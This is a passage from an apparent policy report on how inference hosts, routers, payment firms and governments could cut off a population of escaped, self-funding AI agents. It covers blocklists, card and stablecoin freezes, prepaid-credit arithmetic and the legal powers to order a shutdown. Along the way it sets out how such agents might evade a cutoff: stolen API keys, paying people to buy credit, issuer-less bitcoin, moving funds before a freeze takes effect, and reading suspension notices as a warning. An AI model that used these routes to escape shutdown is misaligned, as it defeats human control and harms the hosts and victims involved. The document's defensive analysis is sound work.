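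The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Such centres already exist for banks, electricity companies and other industries. This one could warn a hospital about an agent population and collect evidence from victims that hosts would find very useful. But the proposal does not mention inference hosts or routers, and warning a hospital does not stop the agents' inference.

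A list would not need every host to join at the start. The largest routers could adopt it first, followed by the hosts that sell the most inference directly.

### Antitrust and privacy limits

American antitrust law usually lets a company choose its own customers, but an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customers may be illegal. Blocklists reduce this risk because the companies share evidence and each makes its own decision. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

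The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted private companies from the antitrust laws when they exchange technical signs of a cyber threat. However, it does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. A host could probably rely on it to report that a certain key had appeared in a break-in, but relying on it for a contract that required every host to refuse a customer would be riskier. Because the act covers cybersecurity threats, it might not apply to agents that copied themselves and earned money without breaking into anything. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and revived it the next month for only a short period, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent arrangement.

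The law thus favours a list that each company is free to ignore, but a cutoff works best if every company follows it. Companies could reduce this conflict by agreeing on the format, the standard of evidence and the start time, while each decides for itself whether to refuse an account. They would also have to keep prices and business plans out of their discussions. A binding agreement to refuse only accounts caught breaking into computers might survive in court, but few companies would want to be the test case.

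Privacy law limits what an entry can contain. The 2015 act requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. In the European Union, email addresses and payment details are usually personal data, even when scrambled, if someone can still link them to a person. Companies can process such data to protect their networks, but only as much as is necessary. European law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, which might include cutting off all access to inference for someone who runs a business alone.

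Scrambling protects customers less than it seems to, because someone with a list of a billion email addresses could scramble each one in the same way and see which results matched the entries. The operator could prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, but every host with a local copy would need the key to recognise its own customers, and one careless host could leak it. Hosts could instead send their queries to the operator, which would keep the key safe but let the operator see which companies each customer used.

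People in the EU can also generally ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the operator had to answer at once, an agent using someone's identity could find out whether it was on the list. But the law allows some exceptions and normally gives organisations a month to reply, so in an emergency cutoff the companies would have acted before the answer arrived.

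## Whether stopping payments would stop the agents

Payment companies could act on a blocklist too. Stripe handles payments for both OpenRouter and DeepInfra, so it might notice one card paying for accounts at several hosts, which no single host could see. If Stripe refused the card, the agents couldn't use it to buy anything more from those hosts, but they could still spend credit they had already bought.

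### Who can refuse a payment

If an agent uses a card to buy $100 of credit from a router, the router passes the card details to its bank, often through a processor such as Stripe (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012). That bank sends a request over the card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment, often within seconds. If it approves, the money follows about a day later.

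Any of these companies can refuse, but some can do so much more precisely than others. The issuing bank can cancel a single card everywhere at once. The router's bank deals only with the router, not with the router's users, so dropping the router would cut off everyone who pays the router by card.

An agent can also pay OpenRouter from a cryptocurrency wallet through Coinbase. Coinbase can decline the payment, and if the agent pays in a stablecoin, the company that issues the coin can usually freeze it in the wallet.

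A newer method, x402, lets software pay for each request without opening an account or buying credit. Coinbase's *How x402 works* describes the steps. The agent requests a service, and the seller's server replies with a price and the coins it accepts. The agent signs a payment and resends the request. The server then has an intermediary, called a facilitator, check the payment and later settle it. Coinbase runs a facilitator that declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. But sellers can check and settle payments themselves, and then only the seller and the coin's issuer can refuse a payment.

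Some companies already sell inference this way. The Block's *What is Coinbase's x402 protocol?* lists Hyperbolic, the host that LAMEHUG used, as one of them. Stellar, a blockchain foundation, lists Nous Research as another. The sums are still small. Coinbase's facilitator has processed more than 100 million payments on its two main networks, worth about $28 million in total, or an average of roughly 28 cents each.

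| How the agent pays | Who can refuse | What remains open to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Issuing bank, card network, processor, router or host | Credit in hand, another card |
| Stablecoin, to buy credit | Issuer, processor, router or host | Credit in hand, another wallet or coin |
| Stablecoin, for each request | Issuer, host, facilitator if there is one | Another wallet, coin or host |
| Credit already bought | The router or host that holds it | Credit at other companies |
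| Coin with no issuer | Processor, router or host | Any host that accepts the coin directly |

### What happened to spammers who lost their banks

The best evidence that payments can be a bottleneck comes from spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. They traced the links to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software back to 45 sales programmes, which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission. They then tried to buy 120 items, using a new prepaid Visa card each time, and worked with the card issuer to see which bank received the money.

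Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and only 13 banks handled the sellers' side. Three of them served over 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them. That figure doesn't measure sales, and it relies on the assumption that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which repeat purchases mostly confirmed.

The sellers could replace a web address for about a dollar and a server almost immediately, but getting a new merchant account, which a business needs to accept cards, took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse to pay a list of the few banks involved. They expected investigators to update the list faster than sellers could find new banks.

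McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when sellers lost their accounts. Over about two years they attempted 676 purchases from 40 programmes, and 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. Meanwhile, companies whose products the sellers were copying had begun complaining to the card networks. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the network would warn the seller's bank, which could contest the complaint. A bank that did not contest it had to prevent further sales or face rising fines.

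The researchers obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days. The researchers then checked what happened when they next tried to buy from a programme that had stopped using an account.

| Next purchase from the programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
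| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to other banks, and across both trades the share that stopped selling barely rose. Among sellers of pirated software, however, purchases ended after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. Complaints made no such difference among online pharmacies.

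McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one manufacturer targeted every programme and then each new account the programmes opened. One programme told its advertisers that it was closing until it found another bank, and a forum member soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed. The numbers are small, and some purchases may have failed only because sellers recognised the investigators. Even so, changing banks was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could lose more than $1 million.

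The sellers adapted. Some pharmacies asked new customers for identity documents to keep investigators out, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. Others labelled drug sales as groceries or cosmetics, and one software programme took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), the payment processors serving such sellers shared their own blacklists of suspicious buyers.

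### Agents spend money, but sellers receive it

An agent buying inference only has to make card payments, which is much easier than receiving them from the public, as the spammers' shops had to. Banks check a business before giving it a merchant account, but Levchenko and colleagues could use a new card for every purchase. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) draws the same distinction from research on cybercrime, in which accounts and infrastructure are cheap to replace but ways of collecting money are scarce. Inference belongs with the accounts and infrastructure, so these studies give little reason to expect that blocking cards would stop agents from buying it.

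The evidence is more relevant to the agents' income. If they sold something to the public by card, closing their merchant accounts might hurt them as much as it hurt the software sellers, but it would not affect agents that stole cryptocurrency. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' example would also be hard to catch, because it collected its money as consulting fees under a real firm's name.

Stopping payments could also be used against hosts that ignore a blocklist. A host that knowingly served the agents would be a seller, much like the pharmacies. An investigator could buy some inference from it, find out which bank received the money and complain to the card network. This could close one of the main gaps in a blocklist, which is that some hosts don't need a router to find customers. However, the card rules that Krebs on Security describes forbid selling illegal things, and selling inference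 to a customer on a private list may be legal. A month's delay would also be far too long in an emergency, though stopping payments might still help keep the agents from returning.

### How quickly payment companies cut off WikiLeaks

Payment companies can act much faster when they know whom to refuse. WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. PayPal closed WikiLeaks's donation account within a week, Mastercard announced on 6 December that it would stop payments, and Visa followed the next day. American officials had condemned the publication, but no court had ordered the companies to act.

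WikiLeaks later said the blockade cost it 95% of its revenue, and in October 2011 it suspended publishing to concentrate on raising money. Supporters could still send bank transfers and, from mid-2011, bitcoin. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local card processor to handle the donations again, more than two years after they stopped.

To cut off WikiLeaks, each payment company had to find only one well-known recipient, whereas an agent population might pay from thousands of accounts under ordinary names. WikiLeaks also kept publishing for almost a year before the loss of most of its income made it stop. Agents with savings could likewise keep buying inference for some time after their income ended.

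### Freezing stablecoins

The largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Each runs on a program with a list of barred addresses. Once the issuer adds an address, nobody can send the coins held there. With USDT, other people can still pay into a barred address, and Tether can delete the frozen coins. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) warns businesses that keeping the coins in a private wallet does not protect them.

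A freeze could trap a population's savings if the agents kept them at a few addresses, and it could be limited to those addresses. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 705 thefts and other attacks on cryptocurrency systems. Narrow measures, such as freezing particular accounts, contained the losses about as often as broader shutdowns and were slightly faster.

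Tether is much more willing than Circle to freeze money. In February 2026, it froze $544 million linked to illegal gambling within hours of receiving intelligence from Turkey, according to the technology company BlockEden.xyz (2026). Circle's chief executive said in April that his company would not freeze USDC without a court order, according to Spark's *Stablecoin Blacklisting*. Circle's policy would make a cutoff harder, because software uses USDC more often than any other coin for x402 payments.

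The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027, requires approved stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze coins and to obey lawful orders to do so from a court or an authorised federal agency. An order has to identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. American exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and will obey such orders. The act makes freezes possible, but it doesn't help anyone find the agents' addresses or require issuers to freeze coins within a set number of hours.

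Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026) examined 11,085 freezes up to August 2026 on Ethereum and Tron, the two main networks that carry USDT. It compared how long each address had been receiving money with how much money had left it before the freeze.

| Time from first payment to freeze | Money already gone, Ethereum | Money already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41% | 72% |
| 8 to 30 days | 72% | 82% |
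| 31 to 180 days | 72% | 95% |
| More than 180 days | 88% | 99% |

Only about a fifth of the freezes in 2026 came within a week. These times include the time it took someone to become suspicious, and some of the money left through ordinary spending, so they don't show how quickly Tether responds to a request. Issuers seem to be faster when a government gives them the addresses. The blockchain company Range found that they often froze sanctioned addresses within 24 hours of publication, and typically within a week. The evidence conflicts on whether issuers freeze every sanctioned address. Bitquery checked 180 and found that Tether had frozen them all, whereas Range found that only 32 of 88 had been frozen across both issuers.

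A target can also move its money after the issuer decides on a freeze but before the freeze takes effect. Several people at Tether must approve each freeze, and AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* found that some targets had moved their money in the meantime. On Tron the first approval is public, according to the security company BlockSec, so it may warn the target. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses frozen on Ethereum up to August 2025 were already empty when the freeze took effect. Agents that constantly monitored their wallets might move their money in time more often than most human targets do.

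Mistaken freezes can last a long time. Tether has released 1,303 of the addresses it froze, after a median of 49 days on Tron and 386 days on Ethereum. Bitquery considers the owners innocent, partly because companies that label suspicious addresses had flagged only four of the released ones. But the same companies had not flagged more than 90% of the addresses that remain frozen, which weakens that evidence. Still, a small firm that paid for its inference in USDT could hardly wait a year to get its money back. Critics of the Fable 5 order wanted reviews within days.

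### How long prepaid credit would last

Neither a bank nor a stablecoin issuer can take back the credit in an agent's account at a router. How long it lasts depends on how much the agent uses and what the model costs:

days of inference = credit ÷ (tokens per day × price per token).

If an agent sends one request a minute and each request uses 20,000 tokens, mostly for the agent's log, it would use 28.8 million tokens a day. Prices vary widely between models, so the table uses $0.20 per million tokens for a cheap model and $2 for an expensive one, without discounts for repeated text. At those prices, the agent would spend $5.76 or $57.60 a day.

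| Credit in the account | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 21 hours | 2 hours |
| $100 | 17 days | 42 hours |
| $1,000 | 174 days | 17 days |
| $25,000 | More than a year | More than a year |

The first and last rows are OpenRouter's limits for a single purchase. Its terms allow it to cancel unused credit after a year. An agent that bought the minimum each time would stop within a day of losing its card, but one that had put $1,000 aside could run the cheap model for almost six months. A month's credit for the cheap model for all 9,000 hosted agents in the earlier example would cost about $1.6 million, which a population that had stolen a large sum could afford.

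A router can make the agents' prepaid credit useless at once by closing their account. OpenRouter does not refund customers who break its rules, so the agents would also lose the money. If payment companies acted first, the agents would learn that someone had found them while they still had days or months of inference left. It would be better for routers and hosts to close the accounts in the same minute that payment companies refused the cards and wallets. Refusing payments would then make it harder for the agents to open new accounts. A router could also limit how much credit a new customer may hold, though honest customers with large projects would have to top up more often.

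### Payments that look honest or have no issuer

If an agent uses a stolen access key, the key's owner pays. The payment company sees an established customer buying more credit than usual, and blocking that customer's card would punish the victim. OpenRouter can also top up an account automatically if the customer has turned this on, so the agent may never need to buy credit itself. OpenRouter holds customers responsible for most unauthorised use of their keys, which gives the victim a reason to watch for unusual charges, but only the router or host can cancel the key.

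Agents could also pay or deceive people into buying credit for them. Each buyer would use their real name and a genuine card, so the issuing bank would have little reason to object. OpenRouter forbids customers to resell access, but to enforce this rule it would have to notice that someone else was using the account. If investigators identified a buyer, the agents would lose that account's credit but could look for another buyer.

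Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze an agent's money. Some other cryptocurrency networks can freeze money, and a survey cited by Elem and Talmon found active functions for this in 16 of 166 networks. On the rest, a processor, router or host has to refuse the coins when an agent tries to spend them. Some of the pirated software sellers tried taking bitcoin after they lost their banks, apparently without success. McCoy and colleagues note that the success of such payment methods depends on how familiar shoppers are with them. An agent doesn't have this difficulty and needs only a host that accepts bitcoin.

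## Who could lawfully order a cutoff

Hosts, routers and payment companies can already refuse to serve an agent population, as long as they keep to their contracts and don't discriminate on grounds such as race or religion. If enough of them acted on a shared list, they could cut the population off without an order.

An order would matter for companies that refused to act, and for those that wanted to act but feared a lawsuit. For example, a host whose contract promised a large customer 30 days' notice of any suspension might owe damages if it cut that customer off within an hour on suspicion alone. Obeying a lawful order would usually give the host a defence.

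The government can also make a voluntary agreement safer to join. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president approve agreements between private companies and protect the companies from antitrust suits. The American disaster agency FEMA used this provision in 2020 so that competing medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement took months to set up, so hosts would need one in place before an emergency. The act also lapses unless Congress renews it, and the renewal that Bullock and colleagues describe ran only until September 2025.

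For companies that won't act voluntarily, the government would have to use a power that Congress wrote for something else.

| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How fast it works | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Everyone in the United States, including banks | A declared emergency and a foreign interest in the property | At once when published, after weeks or months of preparation | Agents with no foreign owner |
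| Export-control letter | The company that receives it | A decision that certain exports need a licence | Hours | Published models and American users |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Owners of communications equipment | War or a threat of war for cables, any national emergency for some radio devices | Once the president issues a proclamation | It closes equipment, not accounts |
| Botnet injunction | The defendants, and companies a court orders to help | Fraud, or illegal interception of messages | Days, once the evidence is ready | Agents that no person controls |
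| Consumer protection injunction | A company that treats consumers unfairly | Evidence of unfair or deceptive conduct | A day, in one case | Hosts that have done nothing wrong |
| Cybersecurity agency directive | Federal civilian agencies | A serious threat to their systems | Hours or days | All private companies |

### Sanctions on software that nobody owns

Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could reach the whole supply chain at once, because they bind hosts, routers, banks and stablecoin issuers. The president must first declare a national emergency (Casey and Rennack, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*), which is easy in practice. Bullock and colleagues count 71 emergencies since 1976, and presidents had relied mainly or solely on IEEPA in 65 of them, including one that President Obama declared in 2015 over hacking from abroad.

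The Treasury then publishes the names of the people and organisations it is sanctioning. American companies must immediately freeze the property of anyone named and stop dealing with them. The Treasury already lists cryptocurrency addresses beside some of the names, and could add the agents' wallets and email addresses. The list would then work much like a blocklist that companies had to obey.

However, the threat must come at least substantially from outside the United States, and the property or transaction must involve a foreign country or national. A population of agents run by a foreign criminal would qualify, but one that had escaped from an American start-up probably would not. In the first few hours, it might be unclear which had happened.

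Software that runs by itself is hard to sanction. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that mix cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. In Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the programs that nobody could change or control, because nobody could own them and so they were not property. Agents' coins and prepaid credit are easier to treat as property than the agents themselves, but the government would still have to show that a foreigner had an interest in them.

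IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, from the Harvard Law Review, notes that a model's output arguably qualifies. Legion LegalTech made this argument when it sued over the Fable 5 order. If a court agreed, the government could still freeze the agents' money but might be unable to stop a host from sending them text.

The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in February 2026, though mostly in a way that doesn't affect a cutoff. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held 6–3 that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), presidents had mainly used the act to block assets and prohibit transactions. A cutoff would need only those uses. But the ruling would make it riskier to rely on the word "regulate" for a broader order, such as one requiring every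 American host to check its customers against a government list.

### What an export-control letter can do

Officials used export law for the Fable 5 order, which took two models offline within hours. They first informally asked Anthropic to pause its new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When that failed, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter. Such a letter requires a single company to get a licence for certain exports, and it takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

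It is unclear whether the order was lawful. A user abroad receives answers but never the model itself, and American export rules have traditionally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. The Harvard Law Review adds that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet barred users from every country.

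Export law is even harder to apply to an open-weight model. The rules exempt published software, and a model anyone can download is much more likely to qualify than one on Anthropic's servers. The letters also restrict what foreigners can receive. An agent that runs on a server in Ohio and uses an American's account is neither abroad nor foreign, so a host could comply fully with the letter and still serve the agent.

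A legally doubtful order can still work for a while. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Anthropic chose to cooperate instead of going to court. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, according to a letter reported by DW. An inference host would have even less reason to resist an order about a few hundred suspicious accounts. The host's customers might sue, but Legion LegalTech filed its case 11 days after the models went offline, and a cutoff would have succeeded or failed by then.

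### The president's power over cables and radio

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (section 606 in the U.S. Code), sometimes described as an internet kill switch, sets a stricter condition for closing wire facilities than for closing radio stations, which matters for hosts. The president can close radio stations and certain devices that emit radio waves in any national emergency, but must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States to close "any facility or station for wire communication". JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section more broadly, as giving the president sweeping powers over communications in "wartime" or a "national emergency".

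Data centres mostly exchange data through fibre-optic cables, so the stricter condition would probably apply to them. The president might try to use the radio power instead, because it covers any device that emits signals between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added that wording in 1951 to deny an enemy useful signals. Bullock and colleagues think the wording could technically cover many modern computers, but they doubt that courts would accept this reading and think the power is unlikely to be used.

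They also write that nobody has ever used the radio power, which isn't quite right. The notes in the U.S. Code record an order of 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, on the use and control of radio stations. But there seems to be no precedent for using the power against computers.

Even if the power applied, it would be a poor tool for a cutoff, because it lets the president close or take over equipment but has no provision for refusing particular customers. The penalties are also out of date. A company that wilfully disobeyed would normally face a fine of at most $5,000, although an individual could go to prison for a year.

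### Botnet injunctions and the missing defendant

Colgan and colleagues think that if companies will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. Prosecutors have used the courts against botnets for years. Under section 1345 of the federal criminal code, the attorney general can ask a judge to stop certain crimes before anyone has been convicted. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1345*, the judge must deal with the case quickly, can freeze property connected to the crime, and can issue an order without making the government post a bond.

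In April 2011 the government used this power against Coreflood, a botnet that had recorded keystrokes on more than two million computers, according to the Department of Justice. A judge issued a temporary order on 12 April, and investigators seized the botnet's control servers under warrants. The order let the government run a replacement server, which sent infected computers a command to stop the malicious program whenever they contacted it for instructions. The court later extended the order, according to the department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction*.

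Prosecutors can also keep the target from finding out in advance. In *U.S. v. Levashov* (2017), the Department of Justice's case against the man accused of running the Kelihos botnet, their request was sealed and they asked the judge to rule without hearing from him. A cutoff would need the same secrecy. Courts can also require companies that have done nothing wrong to help carry out an order, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 1977 case about a telephone company. A judge could therefore tell several American hosts and routers to close a list of accounts at the same minute.

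Section 1345 covers fraud, banking offences and health-care offences, and prosecutors have combined it with a similar law against intercepting messages, but it does not cover every kind of hacking. The Department of Justice warned that courts might lack the power to stop a botnet that stole company secrets or flooded websites with traffic, and proposed extending the law to attacks on 100 or more computers. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to improve cyber defence, made much the same proposal in *Recommendation 4.5.3* (2022), but the current text still doesn't include it. The law might therefore cover agents that paid with stolen cards but not agents that broke into computers without defrauding anyone.

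The second gap would be harder to fill with a short amendment. Section 1345 applies when "a person" is breaking the law or is about to, and an AI agent isn't a person. Courts do allow suits against unidentified people. In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (S.D.N.Y. 2025), Google won an injunction against the unnamed operators of a botnet of more than ten million devices. Hosts and victims could do the same if people were running the agents. But if the agents had escaped, there might be no one running them. Their former operator would be a person, but would not have intended any fraud.

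Search and seizure warrants avoid some of this difficulty because they target places and property. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* describes a federal rule that lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts. The rule could help against agents running on hijacked machines, which hosts cannot cut off, but it doesn't require a host to stop selling inference.

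### A host disconnected by court order

In June 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, persuaded a court to order the disconnection of an entire hosting company. Pricewert, better known as 3FN, kept servers in San Jose, California. The FTC alleged that Pricewert recruited criminals as customers, shielded them from complaints and knowingly hosted child sexual abuse material, malicious software and servers that controlled botnets. It argued that this was an unfair practice under consumer law.

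A judge signed a temporary order on 2 June, a day after the FTC filed its complaint and without hearing from Pricewert first. The order required the data centres housing the company's servers, and the companies connecting them to the internet, to stop serving it. In 2010 the court made the shutdown permanent and ordered Pricewert to hand over about $1.08 million. The Supreme Court has since ruled that the FTC cannot recover money under this part of its law, but it can still ask for an injunction.

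The McColo disconnection seven months earlier happened because two companies chose to act. In the Pricewert case the court ordered the disconnection, and did so quickly because the FTC had already prepared its evidence. The same method might work against an American inference host that knowingly served an agent population and ignored every warning, but it would not work against an ordinary host that had sold inference to the agents unknowingly. Disconnecting a host also cuts off any honest customers it has.

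The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has the most relevant expertise but less power than the FTC. It can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect a dangerous product, sometimes within a day or two. It can warn private companies and, in limited cases, use a subpoena to find out who owns a vulnerable device, but it can't order a host to refuse a customer.

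### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, the power to order a cutoff by some companies. Critics have mostly discussed whether such a power should exist. Whether it would help against a population of misbehaving agents depends on the bill's details, starting with which companies it covers.

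The bill covers a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or an API, and together with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company need not have developed the system itself, so a host that earns enough from someone else's open-weight model could qualify, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the bill as a duty on developers.

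Some open-weight models might not meet the computing test. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million. At the same $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million GPU-hours, or about 18 times as much. Newer models are larger, and the total would rise if the government also counted failed experiments. But a regulator would have to estimate the cost from outside, and the developer might be a Chinese company with no reason to help.

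The revenue test would exclude most hosts. At $0.20 per million tokens, a host would have to sell about 6.8 trillion tokens a day to earn $500 million in a year. That is more than two thirds of the 10 trillion a day that OpenRouter reported in August across all its models and hosts. At $2 per million tokens, the host would need to sell about 680 billion a day.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could probably pass the $500 million threshold if the government added up their income from every qualifying model, but they might not if it judged each model separately. The wording allows either reading. Press reports in late 2025 put the yearly revenue of Together AI and Fireworks AI, two of the largest specialist hosts, at roughly $300 million each. They may have grown past $500 million since, but only income from models that cost enough to develop would count. There are many more small hosts, such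 as DeepInfra, and they would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

OpenRouter's position is less clear. It doesn't run the models, but it arguably operates a system that incorporates them. Its revenue also depends on whether the accounting includes everything customers pay or only the share OpenRouter keeps. At an average of $0.50 per million tokens and 10 trillion tokens a day, customers would pay about $1.8 billion a year. If OpenRouter kept 5% and passed the rest to hosts, its share would be about $90 million. The sale to Stripe would make little difference, because an affiliate's revenue counts only if it comes from the AI system.

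The bill does not cover payment companies unless they also run AI systems of this kind. An order under it could therefore close the agents' accounts at a few large hosts but could not stop their cards or wallets. A separate law, the GENIUS Act, covers orders to freeze stablecoins.

The department could later extend the bill's coverage to more hosts. The bill requires it to update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and one factor it must consider, how a model's weights are made available, could be used to justify the extension. The department would also have to consider the burden on small businesses, and a company might argue that it had gone further than Congress intended.

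#### How an order would work

The department could issue an order once it decided that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Most agent populations that had escaped control would meet the second definition long before anyone died, so this requirement need not delay a cutoff.

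The bill's exception for incidents during structured testing might exclude the event that prompted the bill. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this attack began during a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model.

The department could order actions that are well suited to a cutoff. A company would have to be able to suspend "an account, user, or use pattern" that it or the government had identified as a risk. Officials could send a covered host a list of accounts, or a description of the agents' behaviour, instead of making it withdraw a model from everyone. However, the order goes to "the covered entity at issue". That phrase fits a developer whose own model has misbehaved, but not 25 hosts that sell to the same population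 of agents, when most of them have seen only a fraction of its requests. The department might have to issue a separate order to each covered host and prove that each was involved.

Another provision could give the agents advance warning. A company that receives an order must notify the system's users "to the extent practicable" and tell them how the order might affect them. Because the agents are users too, a host that sent notices before closing the accounts would warn every agent that read its email. The host could reasonably argue that it wasn't practicable to notify anyone until afterwards, but the bill ought to allow that delay explicitly.

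The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order while it waited. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill does not say whether that would pause the order, so the court would presumably decide. The bill gives no appeal to customers whose accounts the host has closed, and it sets no end date for an order.

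Penalties for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. That should deter any covered company, since the 7,290 agents in the earlier example brought in only $72,900 a day.

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that he will join the House Democratic leadership when the session ends.

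#### California's earlier attempt

A California bill came closer to covering the companies that own the machines. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models under its control. They would also have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model.

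These duties would have applied only to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second, or very roughly 100,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Many inference hosts use far less equipment. An agent buying a few dollars of inference would also have been far below the level that required an identity check. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. The AI safety law he signed a year later requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but does not require anyone to be able to shut a model down.

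### When a request becomes a threat

Officials who lack the power to order a cutoff might ask for one. They are allowed to share evidence, explain why an account seems dangerous and urge a company to close it, but not to threaten the company in order to suppress somebody's speech. Two American cases show roughly where the limit is.

In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote in his official capacity to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex. He demanded that they stop letting their cards be used there and suggested that they might otherwise be liable for money laundering. Both companies withdrew within about two days. Backpage sued, and in Backpage v. Dart (2015) a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop pressuring the card companies. He had no authority to prosecute them, but the court said that a threat could be unlawful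 even if the official couldn't carry it out. It also observed that a payment company earns so little from one customer that it has hardly any reason to resist.

In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the constitution's protection of free speech. To decide whether an official coerced a company, courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

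A CISA analyst who sent hosts a list of accounts, with evidence of break-ins and a note that each host should decide for itself, would probably be acting lawfully. The same list would look more like a threat if it came from the commerce secretary with a reminder that the host had an export licence pending. The reason for the request also matters, because both court cases involved protected speech or advocacy, and hacking into a hospital is neither. But if the list also included a campaign group that used similar software, the group could argue that the government had used the emergency to silence it.

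The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how quickly pressure can mix with real security concerns. Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* reports that the defence secretary threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to order it to supply its services under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon then applied the label. The judge who later blocked it thought the two threats contradicted each other and that the company had not received proper notice. A host that received a vague warning in the middle of the night could not wait for a judge to rule. It would probably comply, and any innocent customers it cut off would have to sue afterwards.

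### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has strong powers over developers and weaker ones over hosts. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The provider is normally the company that developed the model, so if the Commission told DeepSeek to withdraw one, European hosts with their own copies would not automatically have to stop running it. A host might count as a provider if it had modified the model substantially, but most run it as released.

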